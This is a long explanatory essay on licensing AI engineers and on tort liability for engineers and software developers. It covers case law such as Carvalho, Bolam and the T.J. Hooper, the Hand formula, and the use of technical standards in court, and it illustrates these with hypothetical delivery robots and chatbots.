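Sharma argues that a licence would let engineers refuse unsafe orders. If a hospital tells a surgeon to see twice as many patients, and this would mean treating them badly, the surgeon can refuse on the grounds that it would be malpractice. In the same way, a licensed AI engineer could refuse to skip safety tests or to build a product at all. Sharma's example of such a product is software that claims to judge job applicants' personalities, which some scholars compare to phrenology.

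Licensing could help the engineers in the previous section. An employer that fired one for refusing would have to find another licensed engineer, who would risk the same penalty. In a state like Colorado, the dismissed engineer could also base a lawsuit on the licensing board's rules.

A licensed engineer's power to refuse comes from the requirement that somebody with a licence approve the product. Without that requirement, her employer can release it without her approval. Her power also depends on a standard clear enough to cite. She has a strong answer to a manager if professional rules forbid release before the suicide tests are finished, but the manager can keep disputing what a rule to "do no harm" requires. The right to refuse also protects the public only if engineers use it, and the Hyatt engineers approved the double rods even though they were licensed.

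### Standards, entry and capture

Critics say that AI engineering is too young to license because its practitioners agree on so little. Knight and Leveson made the same argument about safety-critical software in 2002. Sharma reports that Bryan Choi, a law professor who has explored malpractice suits against software engineers, has similar doubts about applying a professional standard to AI. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to agree on something. Doctors have standards for prescribing some drugs even though they don't know why those drugs work.

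The Hyatt case gives Sharma's reply some support. Duncan lost his licence because he told people that a design was safe without doing the work to find out, not because of a disputed question of engineering. A board could punish an AI engineer for the same thing long before the profession agreed on which safety tests were best. It could, for instance, require her to keep records of her tests and describe them truthfully.

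The reply is incomplete, though. Once Duncan had done his calculation, he could have compared the result with the load that Kansas City's building code required the joint to carry. An engineer who has tested a chatbot on 5,000 conversations about self-harm and found eleven bad answers has no such figure to compare them with. A board could make her report the eleven bad answers, but it could not yet tell her whether to release the chatbot.

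Licences may also keep competent people out. Knight and Leveson pointed out that many good programmers have no computing degree. They added that an easy exam would do little for safety, while a field short of staff would not accept one hard enough to exclude many people. Sharma concedes that some licences are hard to defend, and notes that cosmetologists must train for about ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Sharma still argues that critics have not shown that licensing in general fails to improve quality, and that even severe critics accept it where customers cannot judge a service for themselves. But the burden of proof should fall on supporters of licensing, because a law that stops people from doing their jobs needs evidence that it works.

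Sharma expects licensing engineers to work against capture by large companies, because a licence belongs to the engineer, who can take it to a start-up and show it to investors. Licensing companies or models instead would favour firms that can afford lawyers. To keep the profession from protecting itself, Sharma would have at least as many board members from outside AI practice as from inside it, and would let a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards.

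The cost of insurance weakens this argument. Sharma assumes that employers would pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. In 2002, Knight and Leveson mentioned premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions. That would be a minor expense for a company the size of Google but a significant one for a startup with three founders.

Underfunding may be a bigger danger than capture. Sharma quotes a description of state medical boards as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", and accepts that they tolerate bad care as a result. A new federal board would have to investigate some of the richest companies in the world, and Congress would set its budget.

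### Teams, downloaded models and AI-written code

Knight and Leveson asked whether the people who write the requirements, the programmers, the testers or the managers on a software project would need a licence. Sharma's rule about final approval gives a workable answer, since it requires only one signature. The difficulty is ensuring that whoever signs has properly reviewed the work. Gillum sealed a drawing that he had not reviewed, on a project far smaller than a modern AI model. The person who gives a model final approval may be relying on hundreds of colleagues without having seen most of their work.

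A company could divide the responsibility, with one licensed engineer for the training data, another for the safety tests and a third for monitoring after release. Missouri's statute allows something similar by letting an engineer disclaim documents she does not vouch for. But divided responsibility contributed to the walkway collapse. Duncan said he had expected the fabricator to design the joints, while the fabricator took the drawings to mean that Duncan had already designed them. Any such division would need a rule for who is responsible for work that falls between the engineers' assignments.

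Licensing also would not cover developers in other countries. They can publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no American board could discipline them. Sharma's exemption for open-source work also excludes some domestic developers from licensing, though its scope is unclear. Sharma suggests that a licensed profession could forbid Meta's engineers from publishing very capable models, so giving a model away would not always qualify for the exemption.

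Licensing could still reach some AI products built on models from unlicensed developers. Under Missouri's law, the engineer who sealed a building's plans was responsible for joints that an unlicensed fabricator had designed. A board could likewise hold a licensed engineer who puts a downloaded model into a commercial product responsible for testing it. That would cover an American company whose counselling chatbot runs on a foreign model, but not a foreign website that offers the model directly or a teenager who runs it on a laptop.

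The last difficulty has grown since Sharma wrote, because AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and a licence cannot bind a program. In principle, the old rules fit this well enough. Missouri let unlicensed assistants do engineering work if a licensed engineer directed and checked it, and NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the same reasoning to the engineer who sealed AI-drafted plans after a cursory look. The change also makes licensing easier in one way, since a company with fewer human programmers has fewer people to license.

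Checking the work is the practical difficulty, because an engineer who can supervise five junior colleagues and read what they produce cannot read everything that several hundred AI agents write overnight. She could honestly seal a specification of what the system must never do, along with the results of tests that tried to make it do those things. If the law required her to vouch for the code itself, she would have to either limit the work to what she can read or sign code she hasn't read.

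### Whether licensing makes anyone safer

The accidents give only weak evidence about whether licensing makes engineering safer. The Hyatt walkways fell although licensed engineers had approved them, and the Merrimack Valley houses burned after an unlicensed engineer's mistake. We can't tell from either case how often licensed engineers catch errors that unlicensed ones would miss. NSPE, which has campaigned against the exemptions for years, accepts that licensing every engineer would not prevent every disaster and that engineers without licences can be competent. Sharma relies largely on the history of medicine, where standards rose as states began to require licences. But medical schools were adding basic science and entrance exams in the same period, and bacteriology was a new subject, so it is hard to say how much licensing contributed.

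The case for licensing is strongest where a specialist can perform a known check and a company has a reason to skip it. This suggests starting with something narrower than a licence for all AI engineers. As Massachusetts did with its gas law, a state could withdraw the industrial exemption for specific work, in this case work on autonomous machines that a regulator thinks could pose a material risk to the public, and keep it for products such as toasters. The company could keep the plans in its own files, open to audit, so that it would not have to publish its trade secrets.

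Requiring a licensed engineer to stamp the design might work quite well for a delivery robot. Engineers licensed in electrical or computer engineering already know how to test a contact sensor and a circuit that cuts the motor, and they could refuse to stamp the design until the robot had both. For a chatbot, the regulator would first have to decide what the engineer should check.

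## When engineers and software developers owe the public professional care

An engineer without a licence can still owe a legal duty of care to people who never hired them. Two state supreme courts have explained when engineers owe this duty. One case involved a train's electrical grounding, and the other involved a box that protects workers when a trench caves in. Both are safeguards, though neither case involved software.

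### The Seattle monorail fire

In May 2004 a train on the Seattle Monorail caught fire after leaving a station. A shaft in its motor had broken up and struck an electrically charged part. The fire burned through the floor of the two front cars, and a train on the other track stopped alongside to help the passengers escape.

The city owned the monorail, but a private company, Seattle Monorail Services (SMS), ran it. SMS's insurer paid the company $3,267,861 and then sued LTK, an engineering firm that the city had hired in 1999 to examine the trains and recommend repairs. The insurer claimed that LTK had told the city to change the trains' grounding and that the old grounding would have prevented the fire. LTK denied giving this advice, but argued that it would not be liable even if it had. Its contract was with the city, and it argued that SMS's losses were purely financial because SMS did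 not own the trains.

A federal court accepted that argument. On appeal, the federal judges asked the Washington Supreme Court what state law required. The state court answered in *Affiliated FM Ins. Co. v. LTK Consulting Servs., Inc* (Fairhurst, 2010) that the insurer could sue. Justice Mary Fairhurst, who wrote the lead opinion, concluded that a firm that takes on engineering work must use reasonable care to avoid physical damage. It owes this care even to people it has no contract with.

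Fairhurst accepted that businesses should usually divide their risks by contract. In 1994 the same court had refused to let a building contractor sue a school's architect, structural engineers and inspector in tort for $3.8 million in extra costs and delays. But a fire endangers people and property, and its victims may never have had a chance to negotiate with the engineer. Engineers also control their work, so they are best placed to prevent harm, and liability gives them a reason to be careful. Fairhurst acknowledged that liability would probably make engineering more expensive and might bankrupt some firms, but thought safety mattered more.

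The duty requires engineers to act as a reasonably prudent engineer in Washington would in similar circumstances. They do not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Fairhurst rejected a duty of "utmost care" because it would make engineers insurers of their own projects.

Only one other justice signed Justice Fairhurst's lead opinion in *Affiliated FM Ins. Co. v. LTK Consulting Servs., Inc.* Justice Tom Chambers, concurring, wrote for four justices who saw an ordinary case of professional negligence and no need to re-examine a duty that engineers had long owed. Chief Justice Madsen wrote for the remaining three, who agreed that the rule against suing in tort for economic losses did not block the claim, because SMS and LTK had no contract, but left open whether some other rule of tort law might. Six of the nine justices therefore found that LTK owed SMS a duty of care. No justice decided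 whether LTK had been careless.

### The trench in New Jersey

LTK had finished its work about two years before the fire, whereas in *Carvalho v. Toll Brothers and Developers* (Handler, 1996), the engineer's inspector was watching when the accident happened.

A New Jersey township hired the engineering firm Bergman Hatton to plan a sewer and monitor its construction. In December 1987 Francisco Carvalho, who worked for a subcontractor, was in a trench thirteen feet deep when its unsupported walls collapsed and killed him. The inspector, Bruce Stonebeck, knew that the trench had collapsed elsewhere and had been unstable about 200 yards away a week earlier. Workers had used trench boxes on the three days before the accident. Stonebeck also knew that there was no box that day because two utility pipes were in the way, and cutting and restoring them would have slowed the job.

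The firm argued that safety was not its responsibility because the general contractor had agreed to take sole charge of construction methods and Stonebeck was there only to check materials and progress. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence. The danger was easy to foresee, the firm's duties included the condition of the trenches, and it could order the contractor to stop work. The evidence also suggested that the firm knew of the danger. The court therefore held that the firm owed Carvalho reasonable care, and sent the case back for a trial on whether the firm had failed to provide it.

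Justice Handler distinguished an earlier case about an engineer who had only planned upgrades to a chemical plant to meet environmental rules. That engineer owed no duty over a co-worker's dangerous practices, which caused an explosion. The distinction resembles the NSPE Board of Ethical Review's emphasis on assigned roles, but the court also gave considerable weight to the power to act. The engineer who noticed the frozen sprinkler pipes could only warn the owner, whereas Bergman Hatton could have ordered everyone out of the trench.

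Suppose the company that makes the delivery robot hires an outside engineer to keep production on schedule, and her contract lets her halt production. During a test she sees a robot run into a padded dummy and keep pushing. By the reasoning in *Carvalho*, she would probably owe pedestrians reasonable care even if the contract made somebody else responsible for safety. If she couldn't halt production, she would have a better defence, but she could still be expected to speak up. Handler cited a Kansas case about another unsupported trench, in which the court thought the engineer should at least have spoken to the contractor.

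This gives an engineering firm that fears lawsuits an incentive to refuse the authority to stop work, or to send its inspectors less often so that they know less. *Carvalho* gives engineers who have that authority a good reason to use it, but does not require anyone to accept it.

### Ethics codes as evidence

Neither Fairhurst nor Handler relied on a code of ethics or a licensing statute. The New Jersey Society of Professional Engineers submitted a brief in *Carvalho*, but Handler based the duty on foreseeability, fairness and public policy. An engineer would therefore owe that duty even if no professional society's code required engineers to hold public welfare paramount.

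A code of ethics could still help a jury decide what a careful engineer would have done. The leading decisions concern lawyers, and they conflict. In *Smith v. Haynsworth, Marion, McKay & Geurard* (1996), the South Carolina Supreme Court allowed ethics rules as evidence of a lawyer's duty of care if the rule protects people in the plaintiff's position or addresses the harm in question. In *Hizey v. Carpenter* (1992), the Washington Supreme Court barred juries from hearing about the rules. Experts in Washington may take the rules into account, but they must testify about the legal duty of care, not about a breach of ethics.

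In a lawsuit by an injured pedestrian, the paramount clause would probably pass South Carolina's test because its purpose is to protect the public, but it is too vague to help her much. NSPE's more specific rule about notifying someone could support a claim that Stonebeck should have spoken up, but not a claim that a robot needed a contact sensor. An engineer's lawyer could also object that NSPE's code comes from a private society, whereas courts adopt the ethics rules for lawyers.

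Excluding the code might make little difference. An expert in Washington could still testify, without mentioning NSPE, that a prudent engineer who saw an unsupported trench would have stopped the work.

### Whether software developers are professionals

Courts have mostly refused to treat software developers as professionals. In *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, Musser (2025) cites *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992) as an early example and identifies the lack of a formal licensing requirement as a main reason.

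Software companies still owe the general duty of care, so a cyclist can sue the delivery company without proving that its programmers belong to a profession. But professional status can change how a court measures care, and it can help customers who have lost money without suffering physical harm.

The law professor Bryan Choi argues in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that professional status changes who sets the standard of care. He calls the common assumption that professionals owe more care than everyone else a fallacy. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury may decide that a whole industry has been careless, but in a malpractice case it may ask only whether the defendant departed from the profession's accepted practice. The plaintiff usually needs an expert to say what that practice is, and in many states cannot begin a case without a certificate from a member of the profession. Defendants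 may also follow a minority school of thought. But professionals cannot disclaim malpractice liability by contract.

Choi thinks this deference makes sense under three conditions:

- **Unavoidable judgment:** the science is too uncertain to tell practitioners what to do, so they have to use their discretion.
- **A high risk of bad outcomes:** serious harm sometimes follows even when practitioners are competent.
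- **A vital service:** society needs the work despite the harm.

Medicine meets all three conditions. Some patients die despite good treatment, and a jury may too easily blame the doctor in hindsight. If doctors had to pay every time a patient died, fewer people might be willing to practise medicine. Choi points out that courts developed malpractice law when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves, so the courts' deference to doctors was not a reward for high standing.

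On Choi's account, codes of ethics and licences are neither necessary nor sufficient for professional status. Engineers have both, yet he finds that courts have "deprofessionalized" them by second-guessing their experts and holding them to the ordinary standard of reasonable care. He would give conventional software developers professional status, although few are licensed.

If the law treated developers as professionals, some injured people would find it harder to win lawsuits, so campaigners for this change may get the opposite of what they expect. Sharma's proposal to allow malpractice suits against licensed AI engineers has this drawback unless the profession's own standards are demanding.

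Professional status would give codes more legal force. Choi expects that if courts deferred to AI developers' customs, they would enforce whatever standards the field had agreed on. Without that deference, the field's ethical principles can't be enforced effectively until somebody turns them into legal duties.

### A contact sensor that nobody fits

Suppose ten companies make pavement robots that rely on cameras to avoid people, and none fits a $30 contact sensor. One robot's camera fogs up, and the robot knocks a pedestrian over and keeps pushing, which breaks her leg. A contact sensor would have stopped the motor at the first touch.

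Under reasonable care, she has a good chance of winning. Her lawyer can tell the jury what the sensor costs and what it would have prevented, and the jury can weigh that price against the risk of injury, a comparison lawyers call the Hand formula. The company can reply that none of its competitors uses one. The jury may consider this but does not have to accept it, a rule established in *T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without radios. The next section covers both the formula and the case.

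Under the customary care standard, she needs an expert to testify that accepted practice calls for a contact sensor. An honest expert would have to say that nobody installs one. The judge would probably dismiss the case before a jury heard about the $30.

If two of the ten companies fitted the sensor, it would not help the plaintiff much, because the defendant would still be following the majority. If nine fitted it, customary care would favour her, since an expert could easily show that the tenth had departed from accepted practice. Customary care can therefore make the remaining companies adopt a safeguard once it is common, but it gives companies little legal reason to adopt it first.

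The opinions in the monorail case could lead to different results here. Fairhurst asked what a "reasonably prudent engineer" would do, which leaves room to find that all ten companies were imprudent. Chambers referred to the skill, care and learning that members of the profession possess, which a defendant could read as a reference to custom. Neither justice had to decide whether a whole profession could be careless.

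Choi's reasons for deference are also weak in this example. Deciding whether a robot should stop when it touches someone takes little specialised judgment, and a juror can understand the choice. The choice of training data for the robot's vision system is much harder for a non-specialist to judge. A court that accepted his argument could defer to the company's engineers about the training data and still let the jury decide about the touch sensor.

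Even in medicine, courts may be deferring less to professional custom. Choi cites the law professor Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that courts were gradually replacing the custom-based standard for doctors with ordinary reasonable care.

### Choi's case for strict liability

Choi thinks courts should defer to conventional software developers, but not yet to people who build AI models. For now he favours strict liability, under which AI developers would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had been careful.

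Choi's reasons follow from the three conditions. AI developers exercise judgment when they choose a model's structure, training algorithm, settings and data, often relying on what has worked before without understanding why it worked. But they make fewer such choices than conventional programmers, who write each line of code for a purpose and can produce more possible paths through a program than anyone could test. An AI model's errors are also easier to measure than a conventional program's. Choi therefore expects AI experts to agree on standards sooner than programmers have, which would reduce the need for deference.

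He has no doubt that AI will cause harm even when competent people build it. A model only approximates the world, and it can become outdated or fail in a new setting. A medical system trained in a well-equipped hospital, for example, may work badly in one with fewer resources.

Choi's main objection in 2024 was that AI was not yet a vital service. People would suffer acutely without doctors, lawyers or ordinary software, but he thought many AI systems merely improved existing services. He also found it odd to let a field govern itself when some of its leading figures were warning that AI might threaten human existence and calling for a slowdown.

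Choi's precedent is early aviation. In 1938 the first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, classified flying as "ultrahazardous" because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers could control cars, a falling aeroplane could do serious damage, and flying was neither common nor essential. Strict liability faded as aviation became safer and more widely used. Choi expects a similar change for AI, with courts eventually applying reasonable care where experts have agreed on standards and customary care where the work still depends on judgment.

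Strict liability would help the pedestrian because she would not have to show that the robot needed a contact sensor. She would only have to show that the robot caused her injury, whereas product liability would also require her to show that it was defective. But the company could still choose to keep paying for broken legs instead of fitting the sensor.

Choi's claim that AI is not vital may already be out of date in some fields, such as programming. But wide use alone does not meet his condition, which depends on how badly people would suffer without the service. There would be a strong case that AI is vital if a hospital could no longer read its scans promptly without it, but not if a company only used it to write birthday poems. This suggests that courts should not apply one rule to all AI.

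Strict liability also works better for harms that are easy to identify, such as a broken leg. But Choi's list of AI harms includes recommendation systems that correctly predict what people like and lead to bad results by giving them more of it. A court would have to decide whether those results were an injury before it could make anyone pay.

### Musser's case for a duty to customers

Musser would apply malpractice law to software developers, but mainly to protect their customers from financial loss. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that shut down computers around the world and cost businesses billions of dollars. Customers usually have little chance of recovering such losses in tort, because courts expect them to deal with financial risks in their contracts. But software companies write contracts that disclaim responsibility, and customers can rarely negotiate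 better terms.

Musser thinks malpractice law suits this problem because developers know more about their software than customers do. A developer cannot honestly promise software without bugs, just as a lawyer cannot promise to win. Customers have to trust the developer to be careful, because software companies rarely let them check the code. The law already corrects this imbalance between professionals and their clients by imposing a duty of care that does not depend on the contract.

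The duty would extend only to customers and a narrow group of others whom the developer knows will rely on its work. As a possible example, Musser cites law graduates who sued the developer of faulty software that a state agency used to report bar exam results. Without such a limit, one mistake could expose a developer to claims from almost anyone, since every copy of a program has the same bug. People who publish free, open-source software would not owe this duty, because they have no contracts with its users.

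Suppose the delivery company buys its navigation software from another firm, and an untested update leaves every robot idle for three days. Under Musser's proposal, the delivery company could sue the software firm, but the restaurants that lost orders probably could not. The pedestrian with the broken leg would not need the proposal, because the general duty to avoid causing physical harm already protects her. For the same reason, Musser's limit does not conflict with the monorail case, in which the fire had damaged property.

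Musser gives custom less weight than Choi does. For Musser, a developer who followed custom would be presumed careful, but a jury could reject that presumption in exceptional cases. Building a password into a program so that customers cannot change it might be one such case, even if many companies still did this.

Musser concedes that the limit would not fully protect a company with millions of customers. Malpractice law also usually holds individuals responsible, but most developers work for large companies. Choi thinks insurance and new forms of business could solve this problem. Musser is deeply sceptical, because insurers already struggle to cover risks that can harm every customer at once.

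### The English rule

English courts defer to professional custom but can examine the reasoning behind it. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a hospital gave a psychiatric patient electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. The drug was a safeguard, but doctors disagreed about whether its risks were worth taking. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted, and the hospital won. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject such a practice if it cannot withstand logical analysis, though it expected this to be rare.

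If the robot's designers counted as professionals, the pedestrian would probably do better under the English rule than under strict customary care. All ten companies could send experts to testify that cameras were enough. Her lawyer could reply that the sensor was meant for when the camera fails, so evidence that cameras usually work doesn't show that the sensor was unnecessary. A judge could find the companies' shared practice illogical unless they had a better reason for it, such as frequent false alarms that left robots stranded on crossings.

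It is less clear whether an English court would treat the designers as professionals. The best guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice that explains how English law applies to new technology. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement after a public consultation, and the taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

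The taskforce keeps the *Bolam* test for professionals who use AI, but judges developers by what a reasonable person in their position would have done. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that a claim may fail if a "reasonable programmer" would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong. Industry guidance would help a court judge this, and if the system had learned its behaviour, the court would probably focus on the data and the tests. The robot's designers could not rely on this defence, because it is easy to predict that a camera will sometimes fog up.

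Professionals may also be negligent for failing to use AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) repeats the taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours. Even if many other radiologists did not use it either, a court could ask whether they had a logical reason.

Whether a developer owes a duty depends on its place in the supply chain. A company that makes a tool for reading scans may owe one to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the tool would make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose system that other companies build products on, is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that developers are more likely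 to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

A developer may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to fix dangers in its software. This could discourage companies from making repairs, much as *Carvalho* could discourage engineers from accepting the power to stop work. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability* argues that leaving a known danger unfixed is usually the greater legal risk, because it makes an injury more likely and may itself be a breach of duty.

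The taskforce also considered developers who release an AI system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause harm. The taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a court would hold such a developer responsible for creating a "source of danger", but expected this to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems. It compared the developers of those systems to knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit violent crimes.

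A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with a kitchen knife because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. A manufacturer also cannot make a knife that cuts vegetables but not people, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse some dangerous requests, so it is more reasonable to expect safeguards from the developer. A&O Shearman still thinks claimants would struggle, partly because most established developers already have extensive safeguards, which may be enough to show reasonable care. But a developer could not rely on its other safeguards if a claimant showed that it had left out the one that would have prevented her injury.

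## How courts decide whether leaving out a safeguard was negligent

In an American negligence trial, once the court has found that a company owed a duty of reasonable care, the jury usually decides whether the company took that care. It asks what a reasonably prudent person would have done. Good intentions are no defence. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man's neighbours warned him that his haystack might catch fire. It did, the fire spread to nearby buildings, and he had to pay even though he may have honestly believed that the hay was safe.

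### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, put the question in mathematical form in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard to look after it. Hand compared three quantities:

- **B**, the burden of taking the precaution
- **P**, the probability of harm without it
- **L**, the size of the loss if the harm happens

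Leaving out a safeguard is negligent if the burden of adding it (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so B should be compared with the expected harm that the safeguard would prevent, which may be less than the total expected harm from the machine.

Suppose a company is about to put 5,000 delivery robots on the pavement. A system that detects pedestrians and stops the robot would cost $400 per robot, or $2 million in all. The company expects the robots to cause three serious injuries over their working lives without the system and one with it, at an average loss of $1.5 million per injury. The system would therefore prevent $3 million in expected losses, or $600 per robot. Leaving it out is negligent because it would cost less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

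If the system would prevent only one injury, it would save $1.5 million and cost $2 million, so the company could reasonably leave it out. If it would prevent more than one and a third injuries, the savings would exceed the cost, and the company could no longer reasonably leave it out.

The formula also gives designers a reason to stop adding safeguards, which the paramount clause does not clearly do. Suppose the company has fitted the system and is considering a second detector at $300 a robot, which would cut expected injuries from one to a half. The detector would cost $1.5 million and prevent an expected $750,000 in harm. Under the formula, the company would not be negligent if it left the detector out, although a pedestrian might be injured as a result.

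The formula counts a stranger's loss in full, whereas a company that considered only its profits would count just the part it expected to pay in court. Many people still dislike this reasoning because it lets a company weigh its own money against a stranger's injury, and jurors may react badly to seeing the calculation on paper. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a lawsuit over the Pinto, the California court treated Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew about the fuel tank danger. But a company cannot protect itself by refusing to do the calculation, because a jury can hold it to what a prudent company would have worked out.

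A safeguard can also cause accidents of its own. If the robots stop suddenly for shadows, cyclists may run into them, and the company has to subtract those injuries from the ones the system prevents:

| Injuries prevented | Injuries caused | Net saving | Cost | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
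| 2 | 0.5 | $2.25 million | $2 million | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |

These figures are averages, so half an injury means an even chance of one. Based on the last row, the company did not have to fit this particular system, but a version that slowed down before stopping might pass the test.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a case in which a safety routine did harm. After a collision in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car pulled over to the side of the road, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath. Its sensors had detected her, but the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to most crashes, so the accident is a reason to make the routine check under the car first rather than to leave the routine out.

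### Numbers that makers of AI systems lack

The robot company's calculation was easy because the example supplied the numbers. Hand admitted in a later case that P and L could rarely be measured, and they are even harder to estimate for new machines, which have a short track record.

Suppose the company has tested 100 robots for a year without a serious injury. Under a common statistical rule, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three injuries per 100 robots a year (with 95 per cent confidence). For 5,000 robots, that would be 150 serious injuries a year. The company cannot tell from the test whether to expect 150 injuries, three or none, and the decision about the $400 system depended on the difference between one injury and two.

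The company can narrow the range by other means. It can count near misses, drive robots at padded dummies, and look up how badly an object of that weight and speed hurts people. A chatbot's developer has a harder job estimating how much harm a referral to a crisis line would prevent. It needs to know how often suicidal people use the chatbot, how often its answers make things worse, and how many of those people a referral would help. The developer can estimate the first two from its records and tests, but it may have almost no evidence about the third.

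AI developers also disagree about how to measure risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concedes in the US government's main guide to managing AI risks that experts have not agreed on reliable methods. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, takes this as a sign that developers disagree about something more basic than how much risk to accept. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define.

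The formula is least useful for catastrophes. If a model might cause $100 billion of damage, a one in 10,000 chance would justify spending up to $10 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, while a one in a million chance would justify only $100,000. Nobody has the data to choose between those odds. Hyperdimensional said in 2025 that there were hardly any quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and argued that managers tend to ignore such losses because they are so extreme.

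In ordinary cases, a jury can still decide without an exact value of P. It can see, for example, that a $30 contact sensor is worth fitting to a machine that will sometimes run into people. The missing numbers matter most when the safeguard is expensive or its benefit is doubtful, and they usually hurt the case of the plaintiff, who has to prove that the company was negligent.

### The *T.J. Hooper*

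A company may argue in its defense that nobody else in its industry uses the safeguard. The leading case against this defense is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast forecasts of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply one.

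The court held that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. Some earlier decisions had treated custom as decisive. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that the courts have the last word on what is required.

Under this rule, the pedestrian with the broken leg in the earlier example could win even though none of the ten robot companies fits a contact sensor. The rule also removes an excuse that would be especially useful in a young industry, where a few companies can set the common practice by all leaving out the same safeguard.

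The case is a weaker precedent for experimental safeguards. A radio receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and anyone could understand how a sailor would use a storm warning. Choi thinks a reasonable AI developer must know the field's common techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research not yet well established in practice. A contact sensor is much like the radio, but a new laboratory method for detecting deception in a language model might raise thousands of false alarms.

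*The T.J. Hooper* was also a shipping case. A judge decided it without a jury, and the issue was whether the tugs were fit for the voyage. Courts have since applied its reasoning to negligence in general, but usually not to doctors and other professionals whom they judge by customary care.

### Technical standards at trial

An industry's written standards usually carry more weight than its customary practices, but they do not settle a case either. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) is the best survey. Hurwitz and Lu searched a legal database and found 107 decisions that discussed industry standards in some depth. They summarised each one, outlined their analysis, and had ChatGPT look for further patterns and write a first draft, which they revised.

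The survey leaves out unreported cases and settlements, and its sample is too small and mixed to show how often courts take any particular approach. At least one footnote treats two cases as one. The survey is therefore better evidence of the general pattern than of what any single court decided.

The pattern is that meeting a standard almost never wins the case for the defendant, and breaking one rarely wins it for the plaintiff. Much of the argument is about what the jury may hear, since jurors might mistake an official-looking standard for the law. A judge can exclude a standard if it is more likely to mislead them than to help. The answer depends largely on what the lawyer wants the standard to prove:

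- **That a safeguard was possible:** In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiff's experts use a standard that came out after the manufacturer had made the machine, because it helped to show that a safer design had been feasible.
- **That the industry knew of a danger:** In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that an IEEE standard from 1975 did not by itself prove what engineers widely knew in 1974.
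- **That somebody else was to blame:** In *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003), an Ohio court excluded a standard for hammers that the manufacturer wanted to use against the injured user. The jury might have thought that the standard bound him.
- **That an expert is reliable:** In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), a federal court in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards but never applied them to the machine.

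Suppose a delivery robot from 2023 lost the use of its camera and ran someone over. The pedestrian's lawyer could use IEEE 7009, the 2024 standard on fail-safe design, to help show that a fail-safe stop had been feasible. She would need other evidence, such as articles or competitors' manuals from the time, to show that the company should have known about such a stop in 2023.

Because developers keep changing their AI systems, courts will constantly have to decide whether a jury may hear about a safeguard added after an injury. If a company adds a filter a week after someone is hurt, American courts generally do not let the plaintiff use the change as proof of negligence, since that would discourage repairs. They may let her use it to show that the filter was feasible, if the company denies that.

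Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to serve mainly as evidence, and doubt that courts will treat them as safe harbours, which protect anyone who follows them from liability. They argue that a custom or standard deserves respect because it records what an industry has learned, and that most AI standards appeared before the industry had much experience to learn from. Railway companies, by contrast, had years of accidents behind them before their trade association standardised couplers and brakes, and Congress made some of those safety features compulsory from 1893. Car safety standards also followed decades of crashes.

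X-rays are a more encouraging precedent for new technology in court. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895, and American judges were admitting X-ray pictures as evidence by 1897, over the objections of doctors who thought juries would misread them. The courts required experts to explain the pictures. Surgeons soon began taking X-rays in difficult cases, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Developers might similarly start following AI standards because they expect a plaintiff's expert to ask about them.

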